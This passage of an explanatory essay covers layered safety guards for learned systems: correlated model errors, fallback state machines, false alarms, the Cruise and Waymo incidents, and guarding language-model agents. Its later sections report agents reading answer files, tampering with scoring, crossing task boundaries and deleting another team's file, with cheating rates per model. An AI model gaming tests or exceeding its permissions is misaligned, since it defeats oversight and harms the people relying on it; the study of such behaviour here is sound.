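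Radar and lidar can fail together because the software for both sometimes struggles to separate a stationary object from its background. Werling and colleagues therefore measure the sensors separately for each hazardous scenario and model the causes of failure that the sensors share. They concede that using different kinds of sensor reduces the dependence between failures but does not remove it, and that rare failures provide little data for estimating how much remains.

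### Measured correlations between learned models

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran one detector that used only cameras and another that used only lidar on the same road scenes. They recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each detector found. The miss rates below follow from their results:

| Distance from the car | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed, if independent | Both missed, observed |
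|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

Within 10 metres, the lidar detector missed 16% of all objects but 28% of those that the camera detector had missed. As a guard on the camera, it would reduce the number of missed objects by a factor of 3.6, compared with 6.4 if the two detectors' misses were independent. This benefit is substantial, but far smaller than the thousandfold gains predicted by multiplying failure rates. A real car tracks objects over time, so its miss rates would be lower than these.

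Researchers have more data on language models, because they can ask many models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. A guard that works by comparing answers detects mistakes only when the answers differ. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

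Adding more models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from 2026, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the wrong models tended to give the same answer and outvote it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that checking the layers of a system two at a time can underestimate how often they all fail together.

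A common remedy for shared errors is to choose the guard from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers to detect whether a model treats a statement as true, based on the model's internal signals. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In their data, each model's accuracy mattered about as much as the correlation, so a less accurate guard from another family could cancel the benefit of lower correlation.

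All these models fail on several per cent of cases or more, and nobody can tell from such data how strongly two components' failures would be correlated if each failed once in a million uses. Butler and Finelli noted the same limit for conventional software. Experiments can disprove independence at ordinary failure rates but cannot establish it for extremely reliable systems, which produce too few failures to study. Diversity is still worth having, and Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using different sensors, training data and development tools for the separate channels and measuring the correlation wherever possible.

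### A guard that may have no faults

One kind of guard does allow engineers to multiply. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex component that certainly has faults, paired with a guard so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may have none. They call such a guard "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never fail in operation, however long it runs. Let p be the probability that the component fails on a given demand, and q the probability that the guard is not perfect. The argument has three steps:

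1. If the guard is perfect, it catches every failure of the component, and the system does not fail.
2. If the guard is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it misses every failure of the component. The system then fails with probability p.
3. The guard either has a fault or does not, whatever the next demand turns out to be. Its perfection therefore has no bearing on whether the component fails on that demand, and the two probabilities multiply.

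The result is

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p × q.

If the component fails on one demand in 1,000 and the chance that the guard is imperfect is also one in 1,000, the chance that the system fails on a given demand is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. This bound holds even when some inputs are hard, because a perfect guard never fails and the calculation already counts an imperfect guard as failing whenever the component does.

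The second 10⁻³ is much harder to justify than it looks, because the engineer must be 99.9% confident that the guard has no dangerous faults. A guard that fails on one demand in 1,000 is certainly imperfect, so q is 1. With 95% confidence, q is 0.05 and the guard provides only a twentyfold improvement, to 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The bound also depends on several conditions:

- **The guard must be simple.** Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, restrict the result to guards simple enough for perfection to be plausible. A neural network that has already failed in tests is out of the question.
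- **Either part must be able to make the system safe.** A reactor meets this condition if each of two protection systems can shut it down. In a landing system, the guard's order to climb away has to lead to safety every time, or failures of the climb add to the total.
- **Perfection must cover the real hazard.** If the written requirement is wrong, a program can follow it flawlessly and still let the aircraft crash. A guard containing the misprinted spacing formula described in the previous section would be imperfect, however carefully engineers had checked the code against that formula.
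- **The two probabilities must be known.** Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, describe the bound as holding "at the aleatory level", meaning for fixed values of p and q. An assessor who is unsure of both values cannot simply multiply two best guesses.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the developer worked carefully, making p and q both 10⁻⁴, and a 10% chance that it worked carelessly, making both 9.1 × 10⁻³. Each then averages 10⁻³, but their product averages 8.3 × 10⁻⁶, about eight times the product of their averages. Doubt about the developer acts as a common cause because it affects both the component and the guard.

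### Guards that have to recognise things

A possibly perfect guard suits a geofenced drone because a short calculation can check the drone's position. A car in city traffic is harder to protect, because its guard may need machine learning to locate other cars and pedestrians.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide guarded systems into two classes. In an **assuredly guarded** system, the guard uses no machine learning to perceive its surroundings or decide what to do, and engineers can verify it by conventional methods. In an **unassuredly guarded** system, the guard relies on machine learning to perceive its surroundings. Its safety rule may be short and fully proved, but the guard may apply that rule to wrong information about the surroundings.

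The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona on 18 March 2018 shows the problem. The car combined cameras, radar and lidar, and its software changed its classification of a woman walking with a bicycle several times:

| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar | Other |
| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Alternating between vehicle and other |
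| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Lidar | Unknown |
| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle |

The changing labels came "with varying expectations of future travel path", according to an account of the crash quoted in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025). As a result, the tracking software never worked out where she was going, although the sensors had been detecting her for more than five seconds.

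Suppose the car had carried a guard with the rule "brake if an object's path will cross the car's path". The rule is sound, and engineers could have proved that the guard's software applied it correctly. But if the guard had used the same picture of the road as the driving software, it would have had no reliable path to check. The sensors detected the woman early enough for a guard to act. At 20 m/s, the braking guard in the previous section has to act about 2.3 seconds before impact, and by then the sensors had been detecting her for more than three seconds.

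Uber's method of combining the sensors was particularly poor. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that developers now use better methods, but add that nobody knows how to provide strong assurance for those either. They also criticise several proposed safety layers that check a car's planned movements against the main system's picture of the road, because such a layer cannot protect a pedestrian the main system fails to detect.

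Giving the guard its own sensors or its own perception software removes this particular common cause of failure. The guard's picture of the scene can also be simpler. The main system has to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian to predict their movements, while the guard could treat both as objects and keep a generous distance from each. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that the simpler picture would be more trustworthy but say this is hard to demonstrate. The two pictures will also sometimes disagree, which causes false alarms.

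Another proposal is to build a single picture of the surroundings more carefully. The system would predict what its sensors should detect next and become more cautious when the readings differ greatly from the prediction. For example, if a vehicle that the car has been following vanishes from view, the system might infer that an undetected truck is blocking the view and slow down. Bloomfield and Rushby think this design could justify modest confidence, which is less than a safety-critical guard needs.

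### What catching 93.5% of failures is worth

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) measured how many of a perception network's failures one guard caught. Their method, FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), turns a written safety rule into a small program that checks a network's outputs during operation. They tested it in a driving simulator with YOLOv4, a neural network that finds objects in camera images. The rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90% of frames.

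In 100 ordinary runs the guard raised no false alarms. Yang and Wang then made 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network broke the rule without warning in 31 of these, and the guard caught 29 (93.5%). In one run, low sun blinded the camera for about a second and a half, and the network stopped detecting a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The guard detected that a person it had been tracking had vanished at close range.

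Catching 93.5% of failures reduces the number that go unnoticed from 31 to 2, or about fifteenfold. On a component that fails once in 10,000 approaches, such a guard would leave a rate of unnoticed failures of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ per approach. To reduce the rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹, a guard would have to catch 99,999 of every 100,000 failures. The fifteenfold figure is uncertain because it comes from only 31 failures. The true share of missed failures could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 21%, so the reduction could be anywhere from 125-fold to about fivefold.

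In both missed cases, the network had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang attribute the misses to a gap in the rule and propose adding a rule that forbids the label "statue" for a real pedestrian. But the guard checks the network's outputs, and on the road it cannot independently determine that the statue is a person. It can detect when a detection flickers or disappears, but a mistake that stays the same from frame to frame looks like a correct answer. Catching such mistakes would require another sensor or network, which would have its own failures, correlated to some degree with those of the first network.

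The experiment also favours the guard in two ways. Yang and Wang defined a failure as a violation of the same rule the guard enforces, so they did not count dangerous mistakes that the rule does not describe. They also counted detections rather than accidents avoided. A warning prevents a collision only if the car can still stop or swerve in time, and they did not test this.

### Crude guards and capable guards

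Designers of driverless cars therefore have to choose between guards they can verify and guards that can interpret more of what is happening. Automatic emergency braking is the standard example of the first kind. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests that engineers could provide strong assurance for it within narrow limits, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. The braking system needs only a simple sensor, such as radar, and a model of how the car brakes.

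Such a guard acts late and abruptly, sometimes when gentle braking a few seconds earlier would have been enough, and a sudden stop can cause a collision from behind. It also covers only some dangers. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, one study sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, and existing emergency braking did nothing to prevent side collisions at intersections in tests by the American Automobile Association. However, a guard that acts at the last second may not need to determine how the danger arose, because it has only a few possible responses, mainly braking and swerving. Even the simple sensor needs scrutiny, because radar has trouble with stationary objects.

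A guard with learned perception can recognise trouble earlier, respond more gently and cover more kinds of danger, but engineers cannot show that it will miss fewer than, say, one failure in 1,000. Nuclear power stations provide a model for combining the two kinds of guard. The normal control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in if conditions approach the edge of the safe range, and a separate shutdown system guarantees safety if both fail. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system. The limitation system is there to keep shutdowns rare, because they are expensive and disruptive.

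A car's main system might identify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. An emergency guard would detect an unidentified obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A capable guard between them could treat the object as a possible danger and change lanes well before that. If emergency braking would otherwise happen once in 100 hours, and the capable guard handled nine cases in ten, emergency braking would happen once in 1,000 hours. The capable guard would not need strong assurance for this purpose, because the emergency guard would still brake when the capable guard failed.

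This division of labour works only for dangers that the crude guard covers. Suppose 80% of the main system's dangerous failures would lead to a frontal collision, which the crude guard prevents in all but one case in 1,000, and it does nothing about the other 20%. Suppose also that a capable guard catches 93.5% of failures of every kind. If the capable guard gets no credit for frontal collisions, where the two guards might fail together, the figures are:

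| Guards | Share of dangerous failures that get through | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Crude guard alone | 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 = 20.1% | 5 times |
| Capable guard alone | 6.5% | 15 times |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.065 = 1.4% | 73 times |

With both guards, more than 90% of the remaining failures are kinds that only the capable guard covers, so making the crude guard perfect would barely change the total. Changing the car's task can reduce failures more. On a dedicated track with no crossing traffic, frontal obstacles might account for 99% of dangerous failures. The crude guard alone would then reduce the total by a factor of about 90, more than both guards together do on the open road.

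## What should the system do once the guard steps in?

When a guard rejects a command, another part of the system, the fallback, has to control the machine. Catching the component's mistake achieves little if the fallback fails or creates a new danger. Brat and Pai recommend verifying the fallback from every state in which the guard might trigger it, and making sure that conditions that disable the component do not also disable the fallback. The fallback can do less than the component, such as completing a journey more slowly or not at all, if that keeps people safe.

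### Why a train can stop and an aircraft cannot

Engineers have five basic responses to choose from, and they often combine them:

| Response | Where it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A train brakes to a halt | Impossible for an airliner in flight, dangerous in a fast lane |
| Hold the last safe state | A robot arm freezes, a drone hovers | The surroundings keep changing |
| Continue with reduced function | A car with a faulty camera drives slowly to its depot | The remaining functions may share the fault |
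| Switch to a conventional controller | An aircraft lands by radio beam instead of camera | It needs trustworthy sensors and must be ready at once |
| Hand over to a person | A pilot takes the controls | The person may be slow, busy or absent |

Holding is simple to build but often safe only briefly. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s loses its steering commands just as the road enters a curve with a 200-metre radius. If the fallback holds the wheel straight, the car is one metre off its path after one second and four metres off after two, which is more than the width of a lane.

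After a failure, a **fail-safe** system stops providing its service and enters a harmless state. A train can do this because signals keep other trains away from a stopped train. A **fail-operational** system has to keep working after a failure, at least well enough to finish safely. An airliner must be fail-operational because it cannot stop in the air. Hobbs and colleagues note that a spacecraft can wait in a safe orbit. An aircraft can circle, but that uses fuel and only postpones the landing.

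A fail-operational fallback must also work for much longer than a fail-safe one. Suppose a fallback fails on average once in 10,000 hours of use. If it only has to brake a train for one minute, its chance of failing in that time is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. If it has to fly an aircraft for three hours to the nearest airport, the chance is 3 × 10⁻⁴, or 180 times higher.

Cars fall between the two. After a failure, a driverless car should end up in what engineers call a **minimal risk condition**, which usually means standing still. But a stationary car is much safer at the kerb than in a tunnel or on a motorway. *Automated vehicles* (2026) therefore proposes restricting the operating boundary to exclude roads where an emergency stop would leave the car in unacceptable danger, even if the car can drive on them.

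### The states and the exits from each one

Engineers write fallback logic as a **state machine**, which is a list of states with the conditions for moving between them. The example below is for a driverless car and uses made-up time limits.

| State | What happens | Exits |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The learned component drives | To degraded if a sensor fails. To fallback if the guard rejects a command or no valid command arrives for 0.2 seconds |
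| Degraded | The component drives more slowly and the car takes no new passengers | To normal after 60 seconds without a fault. To fallback if the guard steps in or ten minutes pass |
| Fallback | A conventional controller slows the car and steers it to a safe place | To recovery if the danger passes and stays away for five seconds. To safe stop once the car is at rest. After 15 seconds, the controller brakes in the lane |
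| Safe stop | The brakes stay on, the hazard lights flash and the car alerts its operator | To recovery only after a person finds the cause and confirms that the space around and under the car is clear |
| Recovery | The fallback keeps control while the system tests the component's commands without using them | To normal after 30 seconds of good commands. To safe stop if a test fails or two minutes pass |

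Every state except normal driving and the safe stop has a time limit. Without one, a car could keep looking for a parking space on a failing battery. The timers have to run in the trusted part of the system, because a timer on the component's computer could stop if that computer crashed. If two exits from a state apply at once, the car takes the more cautious one. An aircraft would use a holding pattern instead of the safe stop, with a time limit set by the remaining fuel.

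Choosing when the guard should give back control takes as much care as choosing when it should step in. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two designs. An **unlatched** guard gives back control as soon as the trigger condition ends. A **latched** guard keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the system reaching a particular position, or a person giving approval. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system latches for a short time and gives back control once the aircraft's path is clear of the ground.

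An unlatched guard is prone to chattering, the rapid switching described earlier. Suppose a guard triggers whenever an obstacle is closer than 45 metres, and its distance readings vary randomly by about half a metre. If the car is 45 metres behind a truck moving at the same speed, each reading is equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold. At ten checks a second, control would switch about five times a second. If the guard instead returns control only when a reading reaches 50 metres, random variation alone will practically never cause a second switch. Engineers call this gap between the two thresholds **hysteresis**. It also helps to limit repeated fallbacks, for example by sending the car to a safe stop after a third fallback within ten minutes and keeping it there until a technician has inspected it.

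An investigation report by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, describes five degraded states for Cruise's driverless taxis. The car attempts simpler manoeuvres as it loses the ability to carry out harder ones. In the first state, which covers the mildest faults, the car finishes its shift. In the second, it completes its trip under stricter limits and returns for repair. In the third, it pulls over. In the fourth, a secondary system slows the car gradually while steering it away from places such as intersections. In the fifth, after a total loss of the main driving functions, the car stops quickly in its lane.

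### Thirty-six interventions an hour

A guard sometimes steps in when nothing is wrong. If it makes ten checks a second, it makes 36,000 an hour. At one false alarm per 1,000 checks, it would interrupt the component 36 times an hour. If each interruption lasts 20 seconds, the fallback is in control for 12 minutes of every hour of normal driving. To interrupt only once in 1,000 hours, the guard could raise no more than one false alarm in 36 million checks.

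One remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row before interrupting, though each additional check adds two metres of travel at 20 m/s. False alarms tend to come in runs, as failures do, so waiting removes fewer interruptions than it would if the alarms were independent. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next check, the 36 alarms an hour form about 18 runs. Waiting for a second alarm then reduces the interruptions to nine an hour, and waiting for a third reduces them to four or five. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would occur about once in 28 hours and three about once in 28,000 hours.

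The other remedy is to make the guard less sensitive, which causes it to miss more real hazards. Suppose it gives every situation a danger score. Safe situations score 0 on average and hazardous ones 5, and both vary along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold then determines both kinds of mistake:

| Threshold | False interventions per hour | Hazards missed on a single check |
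|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 36 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.01 (one in about 100 hours) | 50% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while a better sensor can reduce both. If hazards scored 8 on average with such a sensor, a threshold of 5 would miss only 0.13% of them, and false interventions would stay at one in about 100 hours.

The right threshold depends on how much harm an unnecessary intervention would do. Hobbs and colleagues compare a lift with a fighter aircraft. Lift doors should reopen at the slightest sign of a person in the way, because a false alarm delays people by only a few seconds and they can usually take the stairs. An unnecessary pull-up in a fighter can ruin the mission. Brat and Pai suggest that more false warnings may be tolerable when the guard protects against a worse outcome. This makes sense for warnings and harmless interventions,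 but a fallback such as hard braking has dangers of its own.

Suppose an unguarded car would crash once in 10,000 hours, and a guard prevents 95% of those crashes. The guard also brakes needlessly 36 times an hour, and one needless stop in 100,000 causes a rear-end collision. Those stops add 3.6 crashes every 10,000 hours, so the car crashes more than three times as often as it would without a guard. In this example, the guard reduces total crashes only if it brakes needlessly fewer than 9.5 times an hour.

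False alarms also lead people to switch guards off. If real hazards occur once in 100 hours, a guard with 36 false alarms an hour gives about 3,600 false alarms for each real hazard. An operator who sees only the interruptions has good reason to disable it. A guard that catches 99% of hazards but is off half the time catches fewer than 50%, so a less sensitive guard that catches 80% and stays on would protect people better. In the F-16, the off switch helped to win pilots' trust in the collision system. The designers also added a setting for low flying with smaller safety margins, which reduces both nuisance alarms and protection.

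### Handing over to a person

People can handle situations that no engineer foresaw, but they need time to respond. In the research that Exponent reviewed for Cruise, attentive drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to a hazard they expected, and about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. At 20 m/s, a car travels 40 to 60 metres in those 2 to 3 seconds, before the driver brakes. Braking on a dry road takes another 33 metres, so the driver needs 73 to 93 metres to stop, while the automatic braking guard described earlier needs 45.

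Those drivers were already steering and watching the road. Someone who has been reading while the car drove itself must also look up, work out what is happening and take the controls, so the figures are a lower limit for a handover. A guard that relies on this person has to warn much earlier, when there is less evidence of danger, so it will raise more false alarms.

Sometimes the person cannot respond. During the F-16 dive described earlier, an automatic voice warned "altitude, altitude" just above 11,000 feet and ordered the pilot to pull up at around 8,000. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed the unconscious student three times to recover. A request for human help therefore needs a deadline, after which the machine carries out its own fallback. Even when the person can respond, the HSE's figure of one missed action in ten means that a human as the last layer of protection would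 reduce the risk only about tenfold.

Operators of driverless taxis rely on people elsewhere to help the cars. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the standard definition of **remote assistance**, in which a remote person gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The car still drives itself, whereas in **teleoperation** the remote person has a more direct role in driving it. Remote help does not always arrive. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reports that many incidents with failing driverless cars required police, firefighters or other first responders, who had to contact remote assistance or disable the self-driving system by hand.

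### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

The Cruise accident mentioned earlier happened on 2 October 2023. The taxi hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the car's data:

| Seconds from the car's first contact with her | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in front of the Cruise car |
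| −0.25 | The car starts to brake |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.8 | The car comes to a stop |
| 3.8 | It is moving again, and the traction control reacts to her body resisting the motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest for good |

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. But the driver would also have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. The Cruise car moved about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) while dragging her.

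The car's collision software was designed to choose between an emergency stop and pulling over to get out of traffic. It had lost track of the pedestrian's position and wrongly registered a side collision, so it chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre should have ended, but the software did not accept this as a place to stop because its map mislabelled the edge of the lane. An unrelated check for faulty wheels finally stopped the car.

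Cruise's five degraded states gave no protection at first, because they were based on the car's own condition and the car had no relevant fault before the accident. The danger was outside the car, and the software chose a fallback based on an incorrect picture of the surroundings. In the state machine above, a latched safe stop would have kept the car still until a person confirmed that nobody was underneath.

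A latched stop also has drawbacks, since a car that stays put after every minor bump can block traffic or be hit from behind. Cruise had introduced the pull-over to avoid this. After the accident, it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the defect could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still.

### A fleet that stopped to ask for help

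On 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars caused trouble by staying still after a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. In a regulatory filing, Waymo (2026) explains that cars wait until an assistant deals with the request. From about 5 pm, requests arrived faster than usual and replies took longer, which left some cars standing at intersections. The company suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm.

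Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

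According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the stops hindered emergency crews. One disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency considers its records incomplete because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork.

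In state-machine terms, the cars had a waiting state that they could leave only when a person replied. This works when requests for help are rare and unrelated. If each of 800 cars stopped for half an hour once every 1,000 hours, an average of fewer than one would be waiting at any moment. A power cut makes many cars need help at once, so it acts as a common cause of failure across the fleet.

A queue then builds up quickly. Suppose 20 assistants serve 800 cars and spend 30 seconds on each request. If each car asks for help once per hour of driving, about seven assistants are busy and the cars hardly wait. If dark traffic signals raise this to once every ten minutes of driving, 38 assistants would be needed to reply promptly. The 20 can answer only 40 requests a minute, so the queue grows until each car stands still for ten minutes for every ten it drives, and half the fleet is stationary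 although no car has broken down. Waymo's actual staffing is unknown because the company declined to tell city supervisors how many remote operators it has relative to its fleet.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and had not adapted them to its current size. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that the company can also tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars at dark signals no longer need to request confirmation.

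This shortens the queue by removing a human check, so it is safe only if the cars can handle dark signals alone. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if none of the crossings went wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 2,300 by the rule of three, and assistants had confirmed some of the crossings, so not all of them tested the cars alone.

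A fault inside the system can stop a fleet just as suddenly. On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service halted on main roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan. Firstpost reported that at least 100 stopped. Some stood in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode (2026). Police blamed a system malfunction and reported no injuries. Stopping may be the best available response for one faulty car, but 100 cars stopping at once can block the roads rescuers would need to reach them.

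Waymo's changes dealt with power cuts, but flooding caused the next disruption. In November 2026, the company paused its San Francisco service again after several cars met flooded streets they could not navigate and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

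## Do guards work for systems built on language models?

A safe fallback is easier to build for a software agent based on a language model than for a vehicle, because the agent can usually pause between two commands without harming anyone. A driverless taxi that stops in the wrong place can block an ambulance. The agent's guard can also take a minute to check each command, while a car's guard has a fraction of a second. The hard part is specifying what the agent's guard should block.

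A braking guard needs only one formula, because a few measurements determine whether the car can still avoid a collision. An agent with access to a company's files, email and payments could do harm in more ways than anyone could list, and the same command can be right or disastrous depending on the circumstances. For example, deleting 10,000 customer records is correct if those customers have closed their accounts. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a range of systems. In some, machine learning only handles perception, and engineers who know the system's purpose can list its hazards and work out how dependable each part must be. In others, nearly everything depends on a general language model with access to tools, and the working standard is "I know it when I see it" because correctness is hard to specify or check.

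Some actions are also impossible to undo. A company can restore a deleted record from a backup, but it cannot recall an email that customers have read. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, and a language model rated 121 of them (3.4%) as irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints or counted the tasks that went well, so they illustrate the kinds of harm but don't give a failure rate.

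### What repeated runs reveal

Rabanser and colleagues released a study of agent reliability in February 2026 and later presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They adapted four measures from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields:

- **Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness** is whether it still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or a user rewords the instructions.
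- **Predictability** is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety** is how often it breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. The first was GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The second was 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 that contained errors such as wrong answer keys. Each agent ran every task five times. They also reworded each instruction five ways and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

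If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency for that task is

(2p − 1)².

Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so unlike pass^k, this measure gives full marks to an agent that always fails. These are the scores of three agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same researchers maintain:

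| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Discrimination | Share of tasks with no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall reliability | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 98% |
| Highest accuracy | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.54 | 99% |
| Lowest overall reliability | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 67% |

Discrimination is the chance that an agent gives higher confidence to a task it passed than to one it failed. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A company could not rely on that agent to ask for help on the tasks it was about to get wrong.

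Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and barely at all on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools well but reworded instructions less well. The most common rule violations on τ-bench were incorrect charges and refunds. A language model judged the violations, so the safety scores also depend on that model's reliability.

GAIA's answers were in a file that the agents could open, and in many cases agents went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The researchers blocked access to both in the final version of the study.

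The newest models it covers are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It does not cover Claude Opus 4.8 or later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so its finding of slow progress may not apply to them.

### Cheating rates and critical targets

A newer measure, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, does cover them. It reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

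*New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about their study, estimates that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%. The last column below shows how often a guard could miss a case of cheating while the system still met the stricter figure, one failure in 100,000 tasks. The rate for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, and the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal.

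| Model | Runs with cheating | Most the guard may miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1 case in 800 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1 in 4,100 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 1 in 8,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 1 in 62,800 |

By the rule of three, a guard must catch about 2,400 cases in a row before testers can conclude that it misses fewer than one in 800. Collecting that many cases at Astra's rate would take 300,000 runs.

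If every run lasted an hour and every case of cheating were dangerous, Astra's failure rate would be 8 × 10⁻³ per hour. That is eight times the limit for a minor failure condition in an airliner and eight million times the limit for a catastrophic one. The comparison is harsh because much cheating does no lasting damage, but the 0.8% leaves out honest mistakes. Rabanser and his co-authors expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, and going from one failure in 100 to one in 100,000 takes three such reductions.

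An instruction can make an agent less likely to take a bad action, such as cheating, but it is not a guard because it cannot block the action. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more often than before.

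### Five layers around a live database

Suppose a shop wants an agent to merge duplicate customer records, correct addresses and remove closed accounts in its production database, the live one that its website uses. The agent sends each command to a gateway and never connects to the database directly. The gateway is a small conventional program that holds the database password and enforces the first four layers below. The shop's staff control the fifth.

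| Layer | What it does | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The gateway's account can edit customer records but cannot delete tables or touch payments | Any command outside those rights | Harmful edits within them, or another password that the agent finds |
| Command check | Fixed rules limit how many records may change | Mass edits and deletions | A wrong value in one record |
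| Trial run | The gateway tries the command on a recent copy and tests the result | Side effects, such as orders left without a customer | Errors the tests do not cover, and effects outside the database |
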